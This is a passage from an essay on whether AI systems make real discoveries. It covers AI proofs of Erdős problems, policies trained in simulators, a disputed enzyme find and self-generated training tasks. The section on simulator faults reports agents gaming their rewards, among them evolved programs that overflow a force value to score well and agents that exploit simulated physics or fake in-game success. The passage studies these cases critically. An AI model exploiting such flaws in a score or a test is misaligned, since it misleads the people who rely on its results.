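Reasoning models have since solved open problems with much less supporting software. Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions, often with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public list of Erdős's problems.

At first it was difficult to tell new solutions from forgotten ones. Quanta Magazine reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge student, announced on Christmas morning in 2025 that an AI had solved problem 333 on Bloom's list. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open. The team had solved four and found old solutions to nine others. A model can therefore seem to have made a discovery when it has only recovered one from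 the literature, as we would expect if the recombination charge were right.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reduces this risk by testing models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Models must submit their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They work without internet access but have an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so they have plenty of existing ideas to combine. All the models tested by late October had a published training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the problems, so they can't have memorized the solutions.

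*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives each model one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 in total, and many of those solutions came in a single release by OpenAI. Companies choose which successes to publish, so the low score on a fixed budget is a useful corrective to their announcements.

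OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August illustrates the difficulty. The company presented solutions to ten problems and said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. It put the cost at less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without result. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two publicly available models later proved one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, once people asked them to. He concludes that asking the right question is often the main barrier. But the people asking in August already knew that the problem had a solution and that the answer was that such groups exist. As with the Nikodym sets, their choice of question may have given the models useful information.

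On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* says this was mostly a single prompt telling the model it was meant to solve the problem even if the problem was open.

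There is little sign here of an outside program that stores candidates and generates better ones from them. A reasoning model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again within one long answer, so some of the selection probably now happens inside the model's reasoning. People also select, by publishing the results from problems where the model made progress. More than nine in ten problems yielded nothing in the release, so this selection effect is large, but it doesn't affect whether a given proof is correct.

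### Old techniques and new proofs

The unit distance problem, which another internal OpenAI model solved in May 2026, is the best case for examining what is new in a machine's proof, because nine mathematicians analyzed the proof and wrote about what they found. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He got many such pairs from a square grid. The number 65, for example, is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so in a large grid each point away from the edges has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all those distances 1.

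Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could never grow much faster than n, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, it would eventually fall below n^(1+ε). The model disproved this by replacing the ordinary grid with many-dimensional grids, built from richer number systems and projected onto a plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified and checked the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In their version, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any value above zero refutes the conjecture.

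Most parts of the proof were familiar. Mathematicians had known since the 1960s how to build the infinite sequences of number systems it needs, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. One of the main steps resembles an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose. People had also thought of trying such number systems on the problem itself. According to Alon and colleagues, the new parts were letting the number systems grow without limit and the two lemmas that turn this into points in a plane. Most experts had believed the conjecture, which may explain why nobody had pushed the idea far enough.

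The model's version was also more complicated than necessary. It used many prime numbers where, as one of the nine noticed, a single prime is enough. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, still wrote that he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, have since built on the proof, using related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures. In Boden's terms, the proof is a good example of combinational creativity.

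Opinion is more divided about October's most celebrated result, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The function's zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros still in question have a real part of exactly 1/2. Nobody had excluded them from any strip of fixed width before the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), said a human author would have received "an instant Fields Medal".

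He was talking about the importance of the result, which doesn't depend on whether its methods are new. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, quote one reader who found "nothing much" original in the methods. They add that the proof contains a new sieve (a technique for filtering numbers), and that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more generous about the whole release and refers to "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". He wrote this within days of publication, so it's an early impression.

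Others worry that the proofs will add little to mathematics even if they are correct. After OpenAI announced in September a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that they warned AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. The unit distance proof is a counterexample, since it led to further results within weeks, but it is unusual in that nine leading mathematicians explained it.

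### What outsiders have checked

A proof in Lean shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. The written paper needs checking too. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

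| Result | Evidence that it is correct | What remained to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Nine mathematicians verified a simplified proof | The best possible value of ε is still unknown |
| Ten results from Astra, August | Lean proofs | Peer review, which none had been through by early August |
| Navier–Stokes, September | A Lean proof | The written paper, which gives a different argument |
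| Zeta function, October | A Lean proof with a nine-line statement; outsiders repeated the computer check | A full reading of the 199-page paper by specialists |
| The other results of 6 October | Lean proofs for fewer than half | Whether the formal statements match the problems, and all the proofs not in Lean |
| Yang–Mills theory, late October | None in public | The whole proof, which runs to 1,147 pages |

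Leech and colleagues say 42 per cent of the 372 results in the October release have formal proofs, while Hindustan Times's count of 127 solved problems would make it 34 per cent. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Some results also depend on others. For example, the claimed proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions uses two results from the same release that nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed.

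### Dividing the credit

OpenAI has published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October results, so outsiders can't tell how much of each result came from the model, the prompt or repeated trials. The Nikodym experiment is easier to analyse because Georgiev and colleagues ran it with and without the hint.

| Contributor | What it supplied | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
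| Seed model | Changes to the code, and whatever it had learned about finite geometry | On Nikodym sets, a cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions |
| Selection | A record of the best programs, for the model to build on | After the hint, early sets left out a fraction of q^(3/2) points and later ones matched the known result |
| Scoring function | A preference for small sets, averaged over many values of q | It ruled out tricks that work for one value only, but nobody tested a different score |
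| Human adviser | The fact that a better size was possible | Without it, the search left out only about q × log q points |

Credit for the result can't be divided into percentages. Removing the hint lost most of the improvement, and using a weak enough model presumably would have too, so by this test the hint and the model each deserve nearly all the credit. The adviser's hint also depended on the mathematicians who first found the construction. In this case the search rediscovered their result, and most of the originality was theirs.

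The seed model's contribution matters most for the recombination charge and is the hardest to measure. If the model had memorized the published construction, the search did little more than retrieve it. If the model derived the construction from general knowledge of finite geometry, the charge is false when taken literally, even though people had already found it.

### An experiment to separate the contributions

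A team could separate these contributions by choosing problems with no known solution, fixing the scoring functions in advance and varying the other parts of the system separately. The proposals would come from a strong language model, a weak one, or a simple program that makes random but valid edits. Half the runs would use selection, and in the rest the proposer would always start from the original program. Some runs would include expert advice, and some would score only complete solutions. Each of the 24 combinations would need many runs because the results vary so much. The team should compare them at equal amounts of computation as well as equal numbers of proposals, since random edits take almost no computation.

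If random edits with selection did as well as the strong model with selection, most of the credit would belong to the search and the score. If the strong model did as well without selection, the solutions were already within its effective support. If success required both the strong model and selection, cumulative selection would have taken the model to results it could not reach alone.

To test for memory, the team would also need two versions of a model, one trained on the usual text and the other on the same text without the papers closest to the answer. The four-dimensional Kakeya problem would suit this test even though it has a published solution, because AlphaEvolve's construction was so close to the published one. If the search reached the same construction with both versions, it can't have depended on the model being trained on that paper. If it succeeded only with the version trained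 on the paper, the critics would be right about that case.

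## Whether discoveries in a simulator are discoveries about the world

The successes described so far come mostly from games and mathematics, where a computer can check a result completely. But a claim about a plasma, a robot's grip or an enzyme is true only if things outside the computer behave that way. A system that learns in a simulator can produce a result that is new and scores very well in the simulator but is false of the world.

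### Games, proofs and theories

In Go the simulator applies the rules that players follow, so a strong move in the program is a strong move on a board. The two sets of rules do have to match, though. One of the attacks that Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues developed against KataGo tricked it into passing too early. KataGo lost those games only because the scoring rules for computer play count some stones that human players would agree to remove as dead. Critics objected that this exposed a difference between rule sets, not a weakness at Go. (The encircling attack doesn't depend on that difference.)

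A proof checker doesn't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Lean's mathematical library, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero. If someone asks for a number x with 1/x = 0 and forgets to exclude zero, x = 0 is a valid answer with a valid proof. That result is true under Lean's definition of division, but it is of no use to the person who asked.

In physics, biology and the study of society, a simulator is a theory written as code, and the theory may be wrong. A simulator can mislead even when its rules are exact, as in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players form and break alliances, so a strategy's success depends on how people respond to it, but self-play replaces those people with copies of the program. Meta's researchers found that self-play alone wasn't enough in a game that requires cooperation with humans, and they trained their program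 Diplodocus to stay fairly close to a model of human play.

Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, on one of the strategies Diplodocus found. Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, by building fleets, which left its western border open to France. Most people playing France didn't attack, because they thought a fleet-based Germany was no threat. The strategy depended on that belief, and only games against people could confirm that they hold it.

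### Arguments and experiments

Philosophers of science disagree about how simulations can produce knowledge. Claus Beisbart (2012), in *How Can Computer Simulations Produce New Knowledge?*, holds that a simulation is an argument that a computer works through for its user. Suppose a program simulates a ball dropped from 100 metres. Its premises are the starting height and the law that the ball's speed increases by 9.81 metres per second every second. Its conclusion is that the ball lands after about 4.5 seconds. That conclusion may be new to the programmer, as with any long deduction, but it's only as reliable as the premises. A real ball takes longer to land because of air resistance, which the program leaves out, so rerunning the program wouldn't reveal the difference.

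Others think simulation resembles experiment. Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that people who run a simulation intervene on a physical system, the computer, and observe what it does. Margaret Morrison argued the same year that some simulations can count as measurements, since ordinary measurement relies on models too.

Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argued that a model can surprise researchers, but only an experiment can also confound them by producing something their theory can't explain. Eric Winsberg distinguishes the two by why researchers trust the results. An experimenter relies on the system in the laboratory being like the one outside, while someone who runs a simulation relies on the principles behind the model. Simulation isn't necessarily the weaker method, since an astronomer would rightly trust a computed orbit over an experiment with marbles in a bowl.

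On Beisbart's view, what an agent learns in a simulator would be the conclusion of an argument: if the world behaves like this program, this policy works. On Parker's view, the agent has made real observations, but of a computer. On both views, we need evidence from outside the simulator before relying on the policy in the world.

The two views do suggest different descriptions of bugs. If a simulation is an argument, a bug is a mistake in the reasoning, because the result doesn't follow from the equations the programmer meant to use. If the computer is the object of an experiment, a bug is a property of the computer that an agent can discover.

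### Faults that agents found

Agents discover such properties often. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in 1994, warned that evolution would inevitably find and exploit any error that let energy leak into the simulation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects similar stories. In one, Robert Feldt used evolution to write software for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. The software had to keep the force on the aircraft low. Some of the evolved programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store, and it recorded the force as zero. These programs earned nearly perfect scores, even though the force would have killed any pilot.

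*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Bowen Baker, Ingmar Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, describes several more cases of agents exploiting a simulator's physics. Two teams of agents played in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. The simulator let agents propel themselves even when their feet weren't on the floor, so seekers learned to climb onto a box, grip it and ride it to the hiders. A person standing on a real box can't move it this way, because their feet push back on it as hard as their hands pull. Hiders exploited the way the simulator handled contact between objects to push ramps out of the play area.

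Dharna and colleagues, in a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, separate flaws in the reward from faults in the environment, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. In one of their cases, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game so that it would appear to have succeeded. Hallucination was a normal part of the game, so the fault was in the test for success. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the fault was in the physics, because the reward for spotting a hider was sound.

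These finds are original by several of the standards that critics apply. No human example contained them, and the makers neither foresaw nor wanted them. But their value depends on what the simulator is for. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter reported an agent that played the 1980s video game *Q\*bert*. It hopped about seemingly at random, and then, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed towards a million. That was a real discovery about *Q\*bert*, because the program is the game. Riding on a box is likewise a discovery about OpenAI's simulator, but not about real boxes.

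### Policies that worked outside

Some policies trained in simulators do work in the real world. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller entirely in a simulator and ran it on a tokamak in Lausanne. The controller read 92 measurements and adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In one test, the plasma's boundary typically stayed within about 0.8 centimetres of its target, and its current within about 0.6 per cent. In another, the controller held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

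The team knew that their simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, so they designed the training to keep the controller out of them. Otherwise, the controller might have learned to exploit the errors, as the hide-and-seek agents did.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Elia Kaufmann, Leonard Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Its best time was about half a second faster than any of theirs. Of the ten races it lost, four ended when it hit its opponent and four when it hit a gate. In parts of the course the human pilots were quicker at the start of a manoeuvre but slower overall, perhaps because they planned no more than one gate ahead.

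Swift also depended on data from real flights. The researchers measured how the drone's motion and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's predictions, then added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further.

A more recent case comes from LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves, or ripples in space, by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. The equipment that steadies the mirrors adds noise. Jonas Buchli, Brendan Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, used a simulator to train a new controller for LIGO's detector in Louisiana. On the real detector, the controller cut this noise between 10 and 30 hertz by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 in parts of that range.

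None of these controllers learned by copying human demonstrations, and all three found ways of acting that work on real equipment. But physicists and engineers had already worked out the relevant physics and put it into the simulators. The controllers learned how to act given that physics, and didn't reveal any that the simulators' makers had left out.

A simulator can also produce correct results that its users wrongly reject. Dharna and colleagues mention programs that proposed quantum optics experiments which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Quantum mechanics is among the best-tested theories in science, so a correct calculation from it deserved more trust than the researchers' intuition.

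### Varying the simulator

Engineers can make a policy less dependent on a simulator's errors by changing the simulator throughout training, a method called domain randomization. Let ξ stand for settings such as friction, weight and delay, which the program draws afresh for every attempt. Training then tries to increase

J(π) = E_ξ[E[R | π, ξ]],

the average reward over all the versions of the simulator as well as over attempts within each one.

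Suppose nobody knows the exact friction between a robot's fingers and a block. Policy A relies on a trick that always works when the friction is 0.5 but only 30 per cent of the time at other values, and policy B works 80 per cent of the time at any value. Training at 0.5 alone would favour A. If training uses 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 equally often, A averages 44 per cent, so training would favour B. If the real friction is 0.62, B would work 80 per cent of the time and A only 30 per cent.

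In 2018, OpenAI measured the effect of varying the simulator during training, using a robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested position after another. On the real hand, a policy trained with the variation managed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with zero for a policy trained without it.

The method protects against wrong values for things the simulator includes, but not against omissions. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search tested its candidates on real electronic components. One circuit that scored well was actually a radio, which used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified a signal from nearby computers. A simulator that varied the properties of every transistor would never have produced this result unless someone had included the computers.

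### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, think such omissions are unavoidable. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can't store the right response to every situation, because it is only a small part of a world that contains many other agents as complicated as itself. It has to approximate, and the best approximation for one situation may be poor for the next. Sutton and Javed conclude that an agent should never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital, they also consider synthetic data, the artificial examples developers generate for training, "a big mistake".

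The claim about agents holds even in Go. In 2007 Sutton, Anna Koop and Silver showed that a small learner that kept adjusting to the positions in front of it could play better than one that settled on a single set of estimates, even though the rules never changed. The claim about simulators doesn't apply to Go, so AlphaZero's success is poor evidence about what simulated training can achieve elsewhere. Silver will have to deal with this difference when he takes his programme of learning from experience beyond games.

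Other researchers are more hopeful about simulation. In August 2025, DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a text description, and presented such models as a way to train agents in an unlimited range of environments. Genie 3 learned how scenes behave from data rather than from hand-written physics. The recombination charge therefore arises again for the simulator, because what an agent discovers in such a scene may be a regularity in the recordings or a mistake the model makes about them.

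The tokamak, drone and LIGO results show that a simulator needn't match the whole world to be useful. The tokamak controller worked despite its simplified simulator partly because it received new measurements thousands of times a second and corrected itself. The hypothesis is more of a problem for discovery than for control, because a simulator used to steady a mirror needs only the few effects that matter to the mirror, while an unknown effect can't be put into a simulator beforehand.

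### Laboratories without a simulator

An agent can avoid this problem by experimenting on real materials. At the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots try to make inorganic compounds that calculations predict to be stable. A program trained on published recipes suggests the ingredients and temperature. The robots mix and heat the powders and take an X-ray pattern of the product, which other programs compare with the one predicted for the target. If the target makes up less than half the product, the system tries another recipe. In *Nature* in 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

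In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues (2024) re-examined the products and concluded that none was a new material. Their main objection is that the calculations assume each element in a crystal has its own fixed positions. In a real powder, two metals may be scattered at random over the same positions, and chemists often already know that disordered version. The ordered and disordered versions can give very similar X-ray patterns, and the critics found the laboratory's automated analysis too unreliable to tell them apart. Ceder replied that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that an experienced person could analyse the patterns better.

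The A-Lab's furnaces produced real powders, but what those powders were is disputed. The software that interpreted their X-ray patterns worked from a list of possible answers that left out the right ones. Acting on the world corrects a system's errors only if its instruments and software can detect them.

Results are easier to trust when they are simple measurements. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* reports that the biotechnology company BigHat used Claude with automated equipment to improve two antibody fragments, making and testing about 1,010 variants in ten weeks. The best version of one fragment bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original and stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher. These figures come from the companies involved, but another laboratory could check them without having to decide what counts as a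 new material.

### The dispute over the ART enzymes

Agents can also look for discoveries in data already collected from nature. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced such a find involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The company says Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. Zimmer's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that the scientists gave the agents five examples and told them to search databases of DNA from oceans, soil and other habitats.

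Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes how about 950 agents, working for some 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates, then to about 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

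The enzyme was already known. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports Anthropic's narrower claim that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the repeats and a neighbouring protein of unknown function. Biologists made one of the viral genomes public in 2021. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), they identified the enzyme but described neither the repeats nor the partner gene.

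Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They hadn't published the work, but they had used Claude regularly for the last three of those years and had shown it drafts of a manuscript and his dissertation. Zimmer reviewed messages and figures that seem to support this account. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told him that many people in the field knew about the systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description, that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

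In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre offers two explanations, though he doesn't claim to have proof. Either information about his work reached the model in training, or people gave the search more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible. The molecular biologist Ilya Finkelstein points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives the agents more credit because they received a broad instruction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

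Mestre's work could also have reached the model through public documents, without anyone using his conversations. Zimmer mentions a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes Mestre found and lists him as a co-inventor. Patent applications normally become public 18 months after the first filing, so some description of the enzymes may have been available for pretraining. It is unclear whether that description covered the repeats.

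One of Anthropic's experiments provides weak evidence against memory as the explanation. The company asked seven of its models to describe the system from its DNA. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models identified the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32 per cent, and in 39 per cent of those file-based attempts it never read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats. If its knowledge of the repeats had come from memory, its success should have depended less on how much DNA it read. The evidence is weak because memory might also have influenced which of the 200,000 genes seemed worth examining.

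Independent discovery is also plausible, because a system can find this kind of pattern without having seen any text about it. Infobae reports that in the same week, a team including Stanford researchers described similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, and that they had found these repeats with a model trained only on DNA.

If Mestre's account is right, the discovery wasn't historically new, however Claude arrived at it. It could still have been new to Claude, as human joseki were to AlphaGo Zero. But if Claude had learned Mestre's results from its training data, the recombination charge would be literally correct.

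### Testing the enzyme claim

Whether the find is about the world and whether it is Claude's own are separate matters, and they call for different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats do something in the virus | Cells make small RNA molecules from them, both in data from a 2022 infection experiment and in Anthropic's tests in *E. coli* | Delete the repeats from the virus and see what changes |
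| The enzyme uses these RNA molecules to make DNA | None; nobody has shown that the enzyme is active | Purify it, supply the RNA and look for matching DNA, then disable the enzyme and repeat |
| The system could edit genes | Anthropic says early experiments suggest that it may be programmable; Mestre says it is nothing like CRISPR | Direct it to a chosen sequence and check for a change there |
| People didn't steer the agents to it | Anthropic's description of the search | Publish the prompts, the five examples and the complete session records |
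| The model didn't learn of it in training | Anthropic's denial and the test on seven models | Let an outside auditor search the training data for the patent and Mestre's drafts |

Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic touts AI-led biology discovery*, so any evidence that the system works as a molecular machine will come from them, even if the idea was Claude's. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says the enzymes are retrons, a known type of reverse transcriptase that makes DNA from a non-coding RNA template. The experiment in the second row of the table would show whether they make DNA this way.

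An outside team could also test the agents' ability directly by planting artificial arrays of repeats beside randomly chosen genes in many viral genomes, then mixing those genomes into a large database. The team would give the agents the same broad instruction that Anthropic says it used. No document available to the model could contain the locations of the planted arrays. If the agents found most of them and reported few false ones, they could evidently have found ART by reading DNA. If they kept finding ART but missed the planted arrays, Mestre's suspicion would look much stronger.

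## Whether systems that set their own tasks escape a fixed objective

People set the objectives for AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve and the tokamak controller. Those objectives determined which results counted as successes, though they didn't supply the discoveries. Some researchers think a system could escape a fixed objective by inventing its own problems.

### The case against objectives

Searching for a goal usually means keeping whatever looks closest to it. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who both worked on evolutionary search, argue in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that this fails for ambitious goals, because the steps that lead to them often look nothing like them. For example, the first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but a nineteenth-century engineer who wanted a computer had no reason to study light bulbs.

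Their best-known experiment put a simulated robot in a maze where heading straight for the exit leads into dead ends. An evolutionary search that scored robots by their final distance from the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Another search, which scored robots only for ending up in places earlier robots had not reached, solved it in 39. However, the maze's walls limited the number of places a robot could end up. If robots could wander outside the maze, they could keep reaching new places forever without finding the exit.

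Inventing problems can keep a search for novelty useful, because a problem provides a test of whether something works. In 2019 Jeff Clune proposed automating this step, so that programs would produce the learning environments as well as the learners.

### What makes a system open-ended

Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the property these researchers want. Suppose a system produces a series of things, and an observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict the one at position T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

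- Novel: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnable: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

An open-ended system produces puzzles that are both novel and learnable. Someone who has seen the first hundred will find the thousandth harder to predict than the two-hundredth, but could predict the thousandth better after seeing nine hundred. Television static isn't learnable, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict what comes next. A program that repeats the same thirty puzzles stops being novel.

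A system can meet the definition of open-endedness without choosing its own goals. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, although its objective never changed. A system could also meet the definition by producing things of no value, such as puzzles whose arbitrary rules grow ever longer.

### Obstacle courses and walkers

The classic example of a system that makes its own problems is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley presented in 2019. A simulated two-legged walker has to cross a course with stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. POET keeps a collection of courses, each with its own walker, and repeats the following steps:

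1. It makes random changes to existing courses.
2. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and prefers those least like earlier courses.
3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. It tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces any that a newcomer outperforms.

In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on one knee. A copy was transferred to a course with small stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When its upright descendant returned to the flat course, it moved faster than the original walker, which had trained further on flat ground without learning to stand.

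Wang and his co-authors then took difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same learning algorithm. These walkers got stuck, some of them in front of a gap, because the reward penalized falling in more than standing still. Gradually raising the difficulty towards the target course also failed on the hardest courses. When they stopped POET from transferring walkers between courses, it no longer produced courses of the hardest class.

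This supports Stanley and Lehman's claim about stepping stones, at least for that learning algorithm. But POET described each course entirely with a few numbers, such as the width of a gap and the height of a stump, so it could not have invented a new kind of obstacle, such as a ladder. A 2020 version could generate ground of almost any shape, but the walkers' only task was still to cross it.

### Language models that write their own exercises

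A programming language is a much less restrictive way to describe tasks. *Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses one, and has a single pretrained language model both propose and solve the tasks.

The proposer writes a short Python program and an input. A code executor runs the program, records the output and rejects programs that crash. The system then hides the program, input or output and asks the solver to recover it. Suppose the program sorts a list and drops the first item, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 3. A deduction task hides the output. An abduction task hides the input, and the executor accepts any list that produces 2, 3. An induction task hides the program and shows examples of what it does. The solver makes several attempts, the executor checks them, and reinforcement learning updates the model as both proposer and solver.

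The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9. This discourages trivial tasks without anyone specifying which tasks would be useful.

R-Zero, released the same year by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, does not use an executor. One model writes maths problems, and a second answers each several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the first model receives a penalty for repeating itself.

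Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, suspected that both methods mainly revisit familiar material. Their system starts with the single problem "What is 1+1?" and also treats the most common answer as correct. One model both writes and solves the problems. It receives a higher reward for a problem if solving it takes many steps and if the problem differs in meaning from all earlier ones. A separate pretrained language model is used to measure that difference.

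The table gives average scores on seven sets of maths problems, with one attempt per problem. The column for human-written problems shows scores from the better of two training sets, each with more than 7,000 examples.

| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Human-written problems | OpenSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.6 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
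| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.9 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.0 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Kwan and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, on models that had already been through a lot of further training. Both methods had shown much larger gains in their developers' own tests, which started from models without that training. Single-attempt scores also can't show whether OpenSIR taught the models anything the seed models couldn't have found with more attempts.

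The team removed parts of OpenSIR one at a time, using the smallest model. Without the reward for variety, the score fell from 29.6 to 26.8, and the number of distinct mathematical concepts in the problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328. When only the solver learned, the score was 25.9, barely above the starting point. The fixed proposer couldn't adjust to the improving solver, so its problems varied widely in difficulty.

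Making the problems harder didn't help either. OpenSIR normally rejects a problem if fewer than half of the solver's answers agree. Lowering this threshold to one in ten let in harder problems, but many of them had wrong reference answers. GPT-5 agreed with the reference answer on 71 per cent of problems under the normal threshold and 42 per cent under the lower one. The solver's score fell to 26.0 with the lower threshold. Answers may disagree because a problem is hard or because it is flawed, and the level of agreement alone doesn't easily distinguish the two.

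### Exercises with checked answers

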